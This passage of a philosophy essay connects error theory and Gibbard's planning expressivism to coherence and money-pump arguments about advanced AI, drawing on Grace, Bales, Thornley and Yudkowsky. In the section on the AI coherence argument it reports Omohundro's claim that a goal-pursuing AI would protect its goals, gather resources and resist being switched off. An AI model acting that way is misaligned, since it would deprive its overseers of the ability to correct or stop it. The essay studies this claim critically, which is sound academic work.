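*What to do when the world doesn't play along* (Isserow 2017) points out that football fans who shout "boo" give us no reason to accept an error theory about booing, because although they don't state truths, they aren't trying to. Likewise, if the diner's critic is only expressing a plan, she has no false belief about normative facts for the error theorist to expose. If she is instead trying to state a normative fact, the expressivist has misunderstood her.

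On a mixed theory, someone who says that there is a reason to do something both expresses a plan and makes a claim that can be true or false. This doesn't reconcile expressivism with error theory, because an error theorist who accepts the mixed theory still thinks that the claim is false.

Kahane (2016), in *If Nothing Matters*, illustrates the dispute with a story told by the philosopher R. M. Hare. A young Swiss guest of Hare's had read Camus and despaired because nothing mattered. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is to express concern about it. The guest admitted that he was concerned about many things, and by Hare's account he recovered. Derek Parfit thought that Hare was wrong about the word, and that some things, such as suffering, really do matter. An error theorist can agree with Parfit about the word and with Hare about the world:

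1. Nothing matters objectively.
2. For something to matter is for it to matter objectively.
3. So nothing matters.

Expressivists accept the first premise and reject the second.

The model of worlds and hyperplans can't represent the error theorist's view, so an expressivist can't treat that view as one more opinion about what to do. The model can represent the view that everything is permitted. In the umbrella example, one of the nine hyperplans permits both taking the umbrella and leaving it, whatever the weather. Someone who accepts that hyperplan thinks that nobody in those circumstances ought to do one thing instead of the other. But she also thinks that both options are permitted, and a full error theorist denies this too. To represent that denial, we would need a hyperplan that permits nothing, and Gibbard's definition excludes those.

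### Gibbard's reply to Mackie

Mackie thought that objective values would be very strange, because the demand to act on them would somehow be part of the world. He also thought that people would need an incredible faculty of intuition to know about them. Gibbard agrees that science finds no such values or faculty, but he thinks it does find creatures who have to settle what to do and how to feel. He argues that if "What ought I to do?" is the question of what to do, we needn't worry that it concerns "queer goings-on" outside the natural world. The question is intelligible, and nobody can get through life without answering it.

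In his reply about intuition, Gibbard distinguishes *de facto* from *de jure* intuitions. A *de facto* intuition is a judgment that someone makes confidently and on no further ground, even when challenged. Psychologists can study these. A *de jure* intuition is a *de facto* intuition that one ought to trust, and on Gibbard's account, to call an intuition *de jure* is to plan to rely on it. A smoker who counts enjoyment in favour of going out for cigarettes, on no further ground, is relying on an intuition, but she doesn't need an "inner eye" for values to do so. Gibbard doesn't defend moral intuition by comparing it with mathematics, because he thinks our ability to get arithmetic right is part of our ability to get ordinary facts right, such as the number of pebbles in a basket, and that nothing similar explains moral insight.

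This would be a good reply if Gibbard were right about what people mean. Mackie could grant that everyone has to decide what to do, and still say that people who call an act right mean that it is right whatever anyone decides. Such a claim would be hard to believe, but people sometimes do mean things that are hard to believe. People who accused their neighbours of witchcraft, for example, were claiming that those neighbours had magical powers, not just expressing hostility.

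Part of the reply still holds even if Mackie is right about meaning. An error theorist in a restaurant, like anyone else, has to choose a pizza, and she can plan what to order without judging that she ought to order it. This leaves open how much of Gibbard's account she can build on such plans.

### Error theory for "reason", expressivism for "rational"

An error theorist could treat claims about reasons differently from claims about rationality. She could say that "the lost cent is a reason to refuse" purports to state a normative fact and is false, while "the diner's preferences are irrational" expresses a plan not to have such preferences. This is consistent, because the two accounts apply to different sentences. It also suits anyone who already distinguishes being coherent from having reasons.

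It is difficult to justify combining an error theory about "reason" with expressivism about "rational". Gibbard can explain both words in terms of plans, since to call the cent a reason can be to plan to give it weight. The usual objection is that people who talk about reasons claim more objectivity than a plan provides. But Gibbard grants that someone who calls an act rational also claims a kind of objectivity. If the objection defeats expressivism about "reason", it seems to defeat expressivism about "rational" too.

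Evidence about how people talk doesn't obviously favour the division either. Woods (2014), in *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox*, proposes a test. It sounds incoherent to say "Go Red Sox! I don't support the Red Sox", because the cheer expresses support. If "murder is wrong" expresses disapproval in the way that ordinary assertions express belief, it should sound just as incoherent to say "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it." Woods thinks it doesn't, since we can understand the speaker even if we wouldn't trust him.

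Woods doesn't apply the test to "irrational". "Circular preferences are irrational, but I don't plan to avoid them" sounds like a frank admission, and is much less jarring than the remark about the Red Sox. One could reply that "irrational" expresses acceptance of a norm rather than a plan, and "That's irrational, but I accept no norm against it" does sound odd. But Woods suspects that when such sentences sound incoherent, it is because we take accepting a norm against something to mean believing that it is wrong. If so, the oddity is no evidence for expressivism.

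The division also undermines arguments that use both "reason" and "irrational". Suppose the critic says, "You know you have conclusive reason to refuse, so it's irrational to accept." On the split view, her premise is always false. She can still mention the cent and hope that the diner gives it weight, and an expressivist may say that this is enough to support a plan. But if it is also enough to support a judgment of irrationality, it is hard to see why claims about reasons should require more.

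### Replacing normative talk

Suppose instead that all our normative talk is in error. Kalf (2023) quotes John Burgess, who asks of the moral case "how, if at all, ought we to adjust our practices" once we have discovered the error. Isserow considers whether we should abolish moral talk, revise its concepts, treat it as a useful fiction or carry on as we are, and she prefers a version of the last.

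Revolutionary expressivists propose that we start using normative words to express plans or similar attitudes, whatever we use them for now. Svoboda's *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists* (2015) makes this proposal for morality. Attitudes that are neither true nor false can't be in error, and Svoboda argues that the new talk could keep useful features of the old, including motivation, disagreement and reasoning. Sebastian Köhler and Michael Ridge made a similar proposal in 2013 for all practical normative judgments.

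The "should" in Svoboda's proposal is fairly easy to explain, because a moral error theorist can still believe in non-moral reasons. Köhler and Ridge have a harder task, because if every practical normative judgment is false, so is the judgment that we should become expressivists. They call this the self-defeat problem.

One response is to make a descriptive claim about what people would do. As Kahane explains, Köhler and Ridge say that the function of normative talk is to help regulate behaviour and emotion, for example by guiding decisions and making people more coherent. They add that people who accepted the error theory would still care about this function, because deliberation serves their interests and human beings can't help deliberating. So they predict that people would be moved to adopt the new talk, without having to say that anyone has a reason to. Kahane doubts the prediction.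 He thinks claims about our interests are themselves evaluative, and that people who believed there was no reason to do anything might stop trying to work out what they had reason to do.

The reformer could also use "should" in the new way from the start. When she says that we should become expressivists, she expresses her plan to talk like one, and says nothing false. This won't persuade someone who wants a reason, but an error theorist can't consistently say anything that would. She could even drop the word and say "Let's talk this way", which isn't an assertion. People can decide things without first judging that they ought to, as when someone starts walking with the left foot because either would do. This is probably her best answer, though it makes her proposal only an invitation.

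The proposal may also undermine the error theory behind it. By Joyce's test, a mistaken assumption is fatal to a way of talking only if the talk would lose its point without it. If expressive talk would do everything that normative talk does now, the assumption of normative facts looks more like the assumption of absolute motion than that of magic powers, and the old talk may not have been in error after all. Simon Blackburn made a similar point against Mackie. Kahane replies that a solipsist might go on treating other people as before, but this wouldn't show that ordinary talk about people makes no claim about their minds. The reply shows that a practice can continue after its assumptions are given up, but a revolutionary expressivist still has to explain why the claim to objectivity was essential to the old talk if people could drop it without loss.

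Woods suspects that the reform would have no real advantage over stating our attitudes in the language we already have. The critic could tell the diner, "I plan not to have preferences like yours." But the diner could accept that as a fact about her and keep his preferences without disagreeing with her. Expressivists want "your preferences are irrational" to be something he can reject.

If the reform succeeded, Gibbard's theory would become a design for a language, and it would no longer matter that people now mean something else. The problems about "not" and about disagreement would remain, since a language that couldn't distinguish indifference from indecision would be a poor replacement. The diner's preferences would also still be circular, whatever his critic meant by "irrational".

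### Keeping only the psychology

The most cautious course is to drop every claim about what normative words mean and keep the claims about planning. People form plans, plans rule out options, and people who notice that two of their plans conflict usually give one up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that some tendency towards instrumental rationality is part of what it is to intend or to act. An error theorist can accept this however broad her error theory is, since it concerns what intentions are and not what anyone ought to intend. She can also keep the hyperplans as a piece of mathematics, because it is still true that no hyperplan includes spending the same Saturday in both Lisbon and Oslo.

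Gibbard has explored the idea that claims about meaning are normative. If they are, and claims about what a person plans are normative in the same way, a full error theorist can't truly say that a traveller plans to go to Lisbon. To keep plans in her account of his psychology, she must identify them by what they do, such as leading him to book flights and turn down invitations.

She still has an account of coherence, but it is no longer an account of coherence *requirements*. She can describe the traveller's conflict and predict that he will probably resolve it when he notices it. If he doesn't, she can say that he is unusual or that he wasn't really planning both trips, but not that he has done anything wrong.

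### Are people as rational as the psychology assumes?

Millgram (2022), in *Practical Nihilism*, argues that there is no such thing as practical rationality, in the sense of rationally figuring out what to do. He contrasts this with error theory, which is a thesis about facts. His case rests largely on how badly people reason about means and ends.

Much of the evidence in *Practical Nihilism* comes from medicine. For centuries doctors used treatments that didn't work. Millgram suggests that they cared a great deal about curing people but not enough about whether their methods did so. More recently, surgeons injected cement into fractured bones without reliable research to support the practice. When two careful studies found it no better than a placebo, some surgeons insisted that they had seen it relieve pain in patient after patient. Millgram thinks medicine differs from other fields mainly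 in that deaths are easy to count. In most other areas nobody has checked whether what people do is effective, and he sees no reason to be confident that it is.

One might reply that these doctors were coherent, since they intended to cure their patients, believed that the treatment would do it, and gave the treatment. Millgram compares them to someone who thinks that seven plus five is eleven but correctly carries digits when he adds larger numbers. His sums make sense given his beliefs, but nobody would say that he has a special kind of arithmetical reason for his answers. Likewise, Millgram sees no need for a theory of reasons that merely make sense given an agent's false beliefs.

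This objection is strong against treating coherence as an achievement in itself, but weaker against the psychology of planning, which predicts that a doctor will give the treatment he believes in, not that his patients will recover. Millgram also concedes that people do some things effectively, such as lifting a cup to drink, and he attributes this to evolution.

Another of his points is more troubling for that psychology. He cites work suggesting that people often abandon long-term plans midway, and that these plans exist to support present choices. A student's plan to become a surgeon may get her through this year's exams even if she never becomes one. If plans often work like this, a person may not need to be able to carry out all of hers together. But even the student's plan has to rule out some options now, or it wouldn't get her to study. The pressure to resolve conflicts may therefore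 be much weaker for plans a decade away than for this week's plans.

### Would plans survive belief in the error theory?

The truth of an error theory wouldn't change how anyone thinks, but believing it might. Mackie expected that a person who stopped believing in objective values might lose some sense of purpose, at least for a time. Kahane argues that the effect of believing that nothing matters would probably be dramatic. His argument runs roughly as follows:

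1. Someone who comes to believe that nothing matters will lose her beliefs that particular things matter, just as someone who stops believing in witches stops believing that her neighbour is one.
2. People's concerns tend to follow their beliefs about value. If a birdwatcher comes to see birdwatching as completely pointless, she will normally stop caring about it.
3. So someone who believes that nothing matters will probably stop caring about many of the things she now values.

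Kahane's claim is about causes. He isn't saying that she would have a reason to despair, since if nothing matters, it doesn't matter that nothing matters. He grants for the sake of argument that she would still take the means to whatever ends she had left. He expects hunger, the aversion to pain and the attraction of sensory pleasure to survive, but not moral ideals or long-term projects. His most extreme example is patients with brain damage who can speak and move but hardly ever do. One of them explained after recovering that "nothing mattered". He thinks such cases show that a conscious human being needn't deliberate, though he doesn't predict that philosophical arguments would leave anyone in that condition.

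An obvious objection is that error theorists seem to live much like everyone else. Kahane replies that most of them are error theorists only about morality, and that people can assert a radical view without really believing it. He adds that anyone who lost all motivation after coming to believe the theory would be unlikely to publish anything about it.

If Kahane is right, the psychology of planning remains true, but there are fewer plans for it to describe. Someone without long-term projects has few plans that could conflict, so she may be coherent simply because she wants so little. The pizza diner is less affected. His preferences among toppings probably come from taste and not from any belief that onion is objectively better than pineapple. They could therefore stay circular after he accepts error theory, and he could still lose a cent by trading on them.

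### Can anyone believe the full error theory?

Streumer thinks nobody can believe an error theory about all normative judgments. If so, Kahane's question about what would happen to someone who believed it never arises. Kahane identifies two assumptions behind Streumer's argument. One is that doubts about normative properties apply to reasons for belief as much as to reasons for action, so a full error theorist must think there is no reason to believe her own theory. The other is that people can't believe something while thinking there is no reason to believe it. Streumer doesn't conclude that the theory is false, since a theory could be true even if nobody could believe it.

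Both assumptions are open to question. Olson offers a reductive account of reasons for belief, on which there could be such reasons even if there are no irreducibly normative ones. Hallvard Lillehammer and Niklas Möller point out that people seem able to believe in God while thinking that their reasons don't support this belief. Kahane adds that someone who became convinced there are no reasons could still come to believe what the arguments and evidence show to be true. She could also come to believe the error theory because she mistakenly rejected one of Streumer's assumptions. Even if full belief is impossible, she could strongly suspect that the theory is true, which Kahane thinks would be enough to weaken her concerns.

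Streumer's second assumption resembles a coherence requirement, but it is a claim about what minds can do, so its truth doesn't depend on any normative fact. If it is false, and someone believes the error theory while thinking she has no reason to, many people would call her incoherent. She could agree with them about which attitudes she has but deny that there is anything wrong with having them.

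## Do coherence arguments about AI need a normative premise?

Defenders of coherence arguments about AI want to predict how capable agents will behave, and their predictions could be right even if there were no facts about how anyone ought to behave. Similarly, someone can predict that a traveller will cancel one of two clashing trips without saying that he ought to. But defenders often mention reasons, incentives and irrationality in making their predictions, and an error theorist will want to know whether the argument works without these notions.

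Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives an early version of the coherence argument. He counts a system as intelligent, whether it is a neural network or a theorem prover, if it tries to achieve some goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. He claims that such a system must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or else others can exploit it, meaning that it loses resources with no compensating benefit "according to its own values". He also argues that even a chess-playing robot would protect its goals, gather resources and resist being turned off, since it can't win games while it is off.

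The philosopher Adam Bales has reconstructed the argument that Omohundro and Yudkowsky inspired. With his names for the three substantive premises in brackets, it runs roughly like this:

1. If an agent's preferences violate any of the four axioms of expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a sure loss of something it values (exploitability).
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not be open to such losses (avoidance).
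3. So they will satisfy all four axioms.
4. Any agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.
5. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as if they were maximising expected utility.
6. Knowing this helps us predict what they will do (informativeness).

The fourth line is a theorem, and the third and fifth follow from the lines before them. None of the six lines contains an "ought". Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that violating the axioms is irrational, whereas the claim about avoidance here is only a prediction. If the argument needs a normative premise, that premise must be part of the support for this claim.

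### From a possible loss to a change

An exploitable agent would lose if someone made it certain offers, but a merely possible loss needn't change the agent. *AI prediction case study 5* raises this problem for Omohundro, pointing out that the theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, lists conditions under which the possibility of loss would lead an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the flaw in its preferences. The chance of loss must be large enough for it to bother. The prospect of loss must motivate it to become coherent, and it must be able to alter its preferences. The pizza diner could fail any of these. He may never have compared his three preferences, he will probably never meet an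 exploiter, he may not mind losing a cent, and he may be unable to change his tastes.

Outside pressure can also make agents more coherent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three routes to greater coherence: the agent may have an incentive to reform itself, the process that produces it may favour coherence, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She stresses that these incentives can work even if nobody is thinking about coherence arguments.

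Defenders of avoidance can therefore say several different things about an agent that is open to a sure loss.

| What they say about the agent | If there are no normative facts | What the prediction still needs |
|---|---|---|
| It has a reason to change | false, unless "reason" means only that changing would serve its ends | a link between having the reason and acting on it |
| Its plans tend to give way when they clash | unaffected | states that work like plans, and a clash that the agent notices |
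| Training and selection remove behaviour that loses | unaffected | losses that actually occur and are cheap enough to prevent |

Coherence arguments are naturally stated in terms of reasons. In the LessWrong discussion of her essay (KatjaGrace 2021), Grace wrote that "Anything that weakly has goals has reason to reform". By weakly having goals, she meant having some sort of drive towards something, at least sometimes. If "reason" refers to a normative fact, a full error theorist will say that the claim is false. Even if it is true, it doesn't yet support a prediction, because agents don't always do what they have reason to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, argues that even knowing what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do. If so, an AI could know that it ought to be coherent and leave its preferences as they are.

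An expressivist reading of "reason" makes the claim that an AI has a reason to change even less useful for predicting what the AI will do. On Gibbard's account, someone who makes this claim is expressing her own plan for what to do in the AI's position, and the AI may have no such plan. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests a similar view, that ethics is an especially general form of deciding what to do.

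The claim is true on a third reading, where it means that changing would serve the agent's ends. But then the prediction depends on whether those ends move the agent to change, and we can ask that without using the word "reason".

A planning account also supports avoidance, because an agent with states that work like plans will tend to give one up when it notices that two of them clash. This claim describes how the states work, so it doesn't depend on any fact about what the agent ought to do. But Gibbard and Bratman developed their accounts for people, and extending them to AI is an inference.

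The explanation from selection requires the least of the agent. Yudkowsky's 2015 Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* describes an agent that pays $50 for each of three taxi rides and ends up where it began, $150 poorer. A programmer may notice the missing money and change the agent, or training may reinforce behaviour that avoids the loss. Neither process has to involve judging the agent's behaviour irrational. The explanation therefore holds even if error theory is true, since the programmer only has to want her money and be able to change the agent.

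But selection removes whatever works against the interests of those doing the selecting, which may not be incoherence. In one of Grace's examples, an AI values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days. Its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but on Tuesday the AI buys one for $15. The AI's preferences needn't conflict with one another, yet the owner has a motive to change them.

The strength of the pressure toward coherence also depends on the environment. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, makes many small corrections so that a system handles its data better. According to *Agency and Coherence*, this puts some pressure on the system to become coherent, but less than it would face among scheming agents that were already coherent. With enough training, even the weaker pressure may add up.

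These distinctions matter to anyone who rejects normative facts but worries about incoherent AI. *Realism and Rationality* argues that normative anti-realism is in tension with some core interests and positions of the rationalist community, the online community where much of this debate has taken place. An anti-realist can avoid that tension if she uses the coherence argument only to predict what AI will do, and explains why AI would avoid incoherence in terms of plans or selection rather than what the AI has reason to do.

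### Why not become less coherent?

Grace questions whether an incoherent agent would want to reform by its own standards. The diner loses a cent through three swaps, each of which he considers an improvement. He could conclude that the loss is bad because he prefers having the cent. He could also conclude, as AI Impacts notes, that the loss is good because it amounts to several improvements. It is unclear why he should reform his preferences because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

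Grace's challenge gets harder to answer as the incoherence spreads. Suppose a woman is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. She will swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, so in a sense she is indifferent between having $2 and having $1. If something else is worth $2 to her, it is worth one apple when she values apples at $2 and two apples when she values them at $1. Grace points out that inconsistent valuations like these might make an agent implicitly indifferent between nearly everything. Such an agent can say that it would be better to become more coherent, but can equally say that it would be better to become less coherent.

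In Gibbard's model, too, no pair of a world and a hyperplan is compatible with all of a person's inconsistent judgments, so they trivially commit her to everything, including the judgment that she ought to become less coherent. The model shows that she has to give up at least one of these judgments, but not which one.

A planner might do better with a plan about losses. Suppose the diner plans to accept each of the three swaps whenever someone offers it, whatever has happened before. He also plans never to end up with his original pizza and less money. He starts with mushroom, and the trading stops when he refuses an offer.

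| What he does | What he ends up with | The plan he fails to carry out |
|---|---|---|
| refuses the first offer | mushroom | to pay a cent for pineapple |
| accepts one swap | pineapple, less a cent | to swap pineapple for onion |
| accepts two swaps | onion, less a cent | to swap onion for mushroom |
| accepts all three | mushroom, less a cent | to avoid ending up with the same pizza and less money |

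Whatever the diner does, he fails to carry out one of his plans. No hyperplan fits all four, because one that required every swap would lead him to the outcome his plan about losses excludes. The plans for the three pairs of pizzas didn't clash when the pairs came up on separate occasions, but the plan about losses creates a clash that he can notice. If he works as planners usually do, he will be under some pressure to resolve it, and nobody has to say that he ought to. This derivation uses Gibbard's definitions, but neither Gibbard nor Grace gives it.

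So the planning account explains why the diner is under pressure to change, but it doesn't guarantee that he will come to satisfy the axioms. He could drop the plan about losses, and then his remaining plans would fit together, but he would go on losing cents. He could also keep that plan and make an exception to another, refusing to swap onion for mushroom when he has already paid to give mushroom up. His preferences would still be circular on every other occasion. Either change makes his plans more coherent in Gibbard's sense without making his preferences transitive.

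Grace could add that the plan about losses assumes what she is questioning, since a preference for keeping the cent is one more preference in the circle. That is formally true, but the preference for money usually has more connections to the agent's other plans. The diner needs money for rent and train tickets as well as pizza, so if he stopped caring about losing it, he would have trouble carrying out many of his plans. If he stopped preferring mushroom to onion, he would only have to change what he orders. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, noting that an agent can often convert the time it wastes into other things it wants.

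This is a reason to expect the diner to keep the plan about losses and adjust something else, but it depends on facts about him. An agent with no use for money, time or anything else it could lose in a circle of trades would have no particular tendency to protect them.

The planning account also helps explain the case of the woman and the apples. She could get from $2 to $1 through swaps she accepts, but it doesn't follow that she has settled on treating the two sums as equal. If someone offered to take a dollar from her for nothing, she would refuse. Grace observes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to think they are indifferent between everything, and that they seem to become more coherent with time. In her March essay, she guesses that becoming more coherent usually leaves an agent much as it was but less conflicted. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere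 from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to end up valuing a red ball at twelve blue ones than to develop an unrelated wish to ride a dolphin.

Bales gives an example in which an agent's own preferences would count against reforming them. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing a successor. If it gives the successor transitive preferences, it must leave out at least one of its own. Say the successor prefers A to C. It will then pay to swap C for A, which is a change for the worse by the designer's preferences. The designer may still accept this to stop the successor from trading in circles, but it has to weigh the loss from such swaps against the loss from circular trading.

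People who reject normative facts face a version of Grace's question about themselves. Carlsmith considers whether money pumps could explain why anti-realists should still be interested in ethics. He thinks some version of this explanation may play a role, but that it doesn't fully capture what draws him to the subject.

### Does violating the axioms lead to a loss?

Bales rejects the argument from exploitability because nobody has produced a money pump for continuity. The closest thing to one, he says, involves an agent that likes A best, then B, then C, and would always choose B over a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. This agent will pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of C, and another to remove a risk of 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent or any smaller risk. It gets something for its penny each time, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss, though paying may seem foolish. Bales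 also imagines an AI that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. It might pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of such suffering, and it isn't obvious that an adversary could exploit this.

He thinks defenders could repair the argument by dropping continuity or by treating it as a simplifying assumption. Without continuity, there are still mathematical models of what the agent will do, though they may be less informative.

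The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a broader objection. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", by which they mean theorems showing that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley argues that there are none. He goes through the usual candidates:

- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, like Savage's, connects axioms about preferences with the maximising of expected utility. Neither theorem mentions dominated strategies.
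- Dutch book arguments do show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only degrees of confidence, not preferences.
- The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky cites, does concern dominated strategies. But it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Money pumps do involve dominated strategies, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses. Thornley questions one of these assumptions with a policy for agents whose preferences are incomplete, under which they never choose an option they consider worse than one they turned down earlier. The woman with the cottage follows this policy when she refuses the cottage without the kettle after giving up the cottage with it.

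Thornley shows that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what choices lie ahead and it can predict what it would do. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy could conflict with its preferences only if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. By transitivity, the agent then also prefers X to Z. An agent that foresaw this would have taken X, so it would never have reached the choice between Y and Z.

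Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. A note to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes his demonstrations as "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". A reviewer on the same page defends the wider project by saying that most critics know only von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and overlook the complete class theorem and Savage's, which have different weaknesses. That is a fair complaint about some critics, but Thornley discusses both theorems and finds that neither derives completeness from avoiding losses.

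A better reply starts from the purpose of the argument. Yudkowsky describes a trader who has 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples for nothing. Yudkowsky argues that if no consistent set of prices could explain her trades, she could have rearranged them and had more fruit. An agent that follows Thornley's policy would avoid her loss, because it wouldn't accept a final basket worse than the one it started with. An observer could then often describe its trades as if they reflected fixed prices, although nothing in the agent had fixed those prices beforehand.

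That may be all that someone who wants to model the agent needs. Bales suspects that a money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model behaviour, though he doesn't defend this in detail. But the description would be available only after the agent had chosen. If the agent hasn't ranked two options, an observer can't work out from its preferences which it will choose, and predicting its choices was the purpose of the argument. Thornley's objection therefore most weakens the strongest claim of coherence arguments, that an agent that avoids losses will have a settled ranking of everything.

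### The price of avoiding every loss

Even if every violation of the axioms made a sure loss possible, advanced AI might remain open to some such losses. The argument that it will avoid them is that human designers, market selection and AI itself will put strong pressure on systems to become more capable, and an exploitable system is less capable than it could be. Bales accepts that this pressure will probably make systems less exploitable, but he doubts that it will remove every weakness.

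He points out that successful institutions often have circular preferences. On a board of three directors, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. Each director's preferences can be transitive, but under majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards still vote this way even though companies compete hard. Presumably the circular preferences rarely do them much harm, or voting has benefits that outweigh it.

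Bales thinks an agent benefits less than it may seem from making its preferences coherent. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right things to trade. If nobody meets these conditions, the agent loses nothing by being exploitable. And even if its preferences were perfectly coherent, someone determined to take its money could still use threats, false information or a better understanding of the stock market.

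Satisfying the axioms may take considerable effort that an agent could have put into something else, such as understanding the stock market. Exact maximisation also takes too much computation for any agent that represents the world in fine detail, so real agents can only approximate it. More intelligent agents might even find coherence harder, because they make finer distinctions and have more preferences to fit together. Bales mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, though he doesn't regard it as decisive.

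He concludes that the work will push AI towards approximating an agent that nobody can exploit, especially in situations it often meets or where exploitation is a serious risk. This is fairly close to Yudkowsky's own view. Arbital accepts that perfect coherence would take too much computation, and claims only that humans won't be able to predict any large violation of coherence in a sufficiently optimised agent. If a violation takes little enough computation for us to predict, the agent can predict it too and remove it.

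The article also lists ways this could fail. Some kinds of incoherence may do the agent no damage, or the process that made it may not have removed them. Someone might also build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computing power and prevent it from modifying itself. Yudkowsky therefore advises against developing AI by a method that relies on the AI being coherent without further safeguards.

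How much pressure remains is an empirical question. Grace notes that humans are still "insistently incoherent" in Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, but that computers have quickly learned to do things that took evolution that long. The human record is therefore a poor guide to how long reform would take in a machine.

### Is the planning account idle?

The planning account may seem unnecessary if selection explains whatever remains of the claim that AI systems will avoid losses. We can predict that training will remove behaviour that visibly loses money without asking what states the system has or what people mean when they call it irrational.

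The objection is right about expressivism as a theory of meaning, since whether "irrational" expresses a plan or states a fact makes no difference to how a trained system will behave. The objection is less convincing about the psychology of planning, because the coherence argument also needs an account of what counts as a loss. Omohundro defines exploitation by the system's own values. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money and is back where she started, but the airline hasn't exploited her if, as Grace says, she just wanted to go to Paris for a bit.

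The same point threatens to make the claim that advanced AI will maximise expected utility uninformative. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Although it ends up where it started, minus three pennies, it could still be maximising expected utility if it values a banana more than an apple at the first moment, a carrot more than a banana at the second, and an apple more than a carrot at the third. We can interpret any behaviour this way by assigning high utility to whatever the agent does and none to anything else. So the claim rules nothing out until we add limits on what the AI might value. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had earlier used this point to argue that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour.

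Grace replies that what happens inside an agent matters as well as its behaviour. She compares two parked cars. In the first, a couple are talking happily. In the second, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their quarrel.

She gives a similar example with a software assistant. It agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. Perhaps the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and money, and it weighs these aims differently in each comparison, its own aims give it a motive to change.

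Another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, objected in the discussion of Katja Grace's argument that nobody has explained what such inner preferences are. He compared expected utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points reach zero. Health points are related to health, and one can prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible wouldn't make much progress. For the same reason, Ngo said he didn't think Grace's claim about having reason to reform was false, but he didn't know what it meant.

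A planning account offers a partial answer: the assistant plans for its user to save money if that aim rules out some purchases, leads it to look for cheaper ones, and tends to change or give way when it clashes with another aim. An outcome is then a loss by the assistant's own standards if its plans exclude it. We still have to infer these states from behaviour, as Ngo could point out, but we can infer them from how the assistant would behave in many circumstances, including when it notices a conflict, and not only from the purchases it has made. That is enough to distinguish an assistant whose aims conflict from one that wanted the odd sequence of purchases all along.

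The answer assumes that the system has aims, a point Shah stresses in the same discussion. He thinks the coherence argument works if one starts by assuming that an agent cares about fairly simple things, but that superintelligence alone doesn't imply that it cares about anything. He mentions a possible superintelligent expert system, and doubts whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, can accurately be described as caring about things. If a system has no aims, its behaviour can't be a loss by its own standards, only by those set by the people and processes that shape it.

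For systems that do have plans, the account can support predictions that selection can't. Omohundro points out that economic competition and evolution act only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. He expects a self-improving AI to consider every possible vulnerability and remove those that wouldn't take too many resources to fix. Selection gives no direct reason to expect this for a weakness that has never harmed anyone. The agent would have to find the weakness itself and see that it threatened something it already planned to keep.

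## Do AI systems have plans of the kind the account needs?

The planning account predicts that an agent will tend to resolve clashes among its plans, so it applies only to systems with states that work as plans. A short test can identify such states. A state works as a plan if:

- it settles a question about what to do;
- it persists, so that the system doesn't reopen the question at every step;
- it filters out later options that conflict with it;
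- it prompts a search for means;
- it tends to give way, or to make another state give way, when the two clash.

Most of this comes from Bratman's theory of human planning, and the last condition draws on Worsnip's account of incoherence. In 1990 the AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque built similar roles into a theory of intention. The agents in their theory also track whether their attempts succeed, as *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains.

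A thermostat fails the test because it keeps to a target temperature without ever having to look for means or turn down an option. A system could pass without being conscious or having any grasp of the word "ought".

### Robots with a filter

Some systems come close to passing because their designers followed Bratman's theory. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, describe a design for an agent that has little time to think and has to act while the world changes around it. The agent has beliefs, desires and intentions, and it arranges its intentions into plans. It works like this:

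1. A plan that still lacks details sets off a search for means. If the agent intends to read a certain book today, it may consider the library and the bookshop. Changes in its surroundings can also suggest options that serve no existing plan.
2. A compatibility filter compares each option with the agent's plans and beliefs. Options that fit go forward for deliberation.
3. Alongside the filter, an override mechanism checks whether the option meets any of the conditions that the designer thought worth reopening a plan for.
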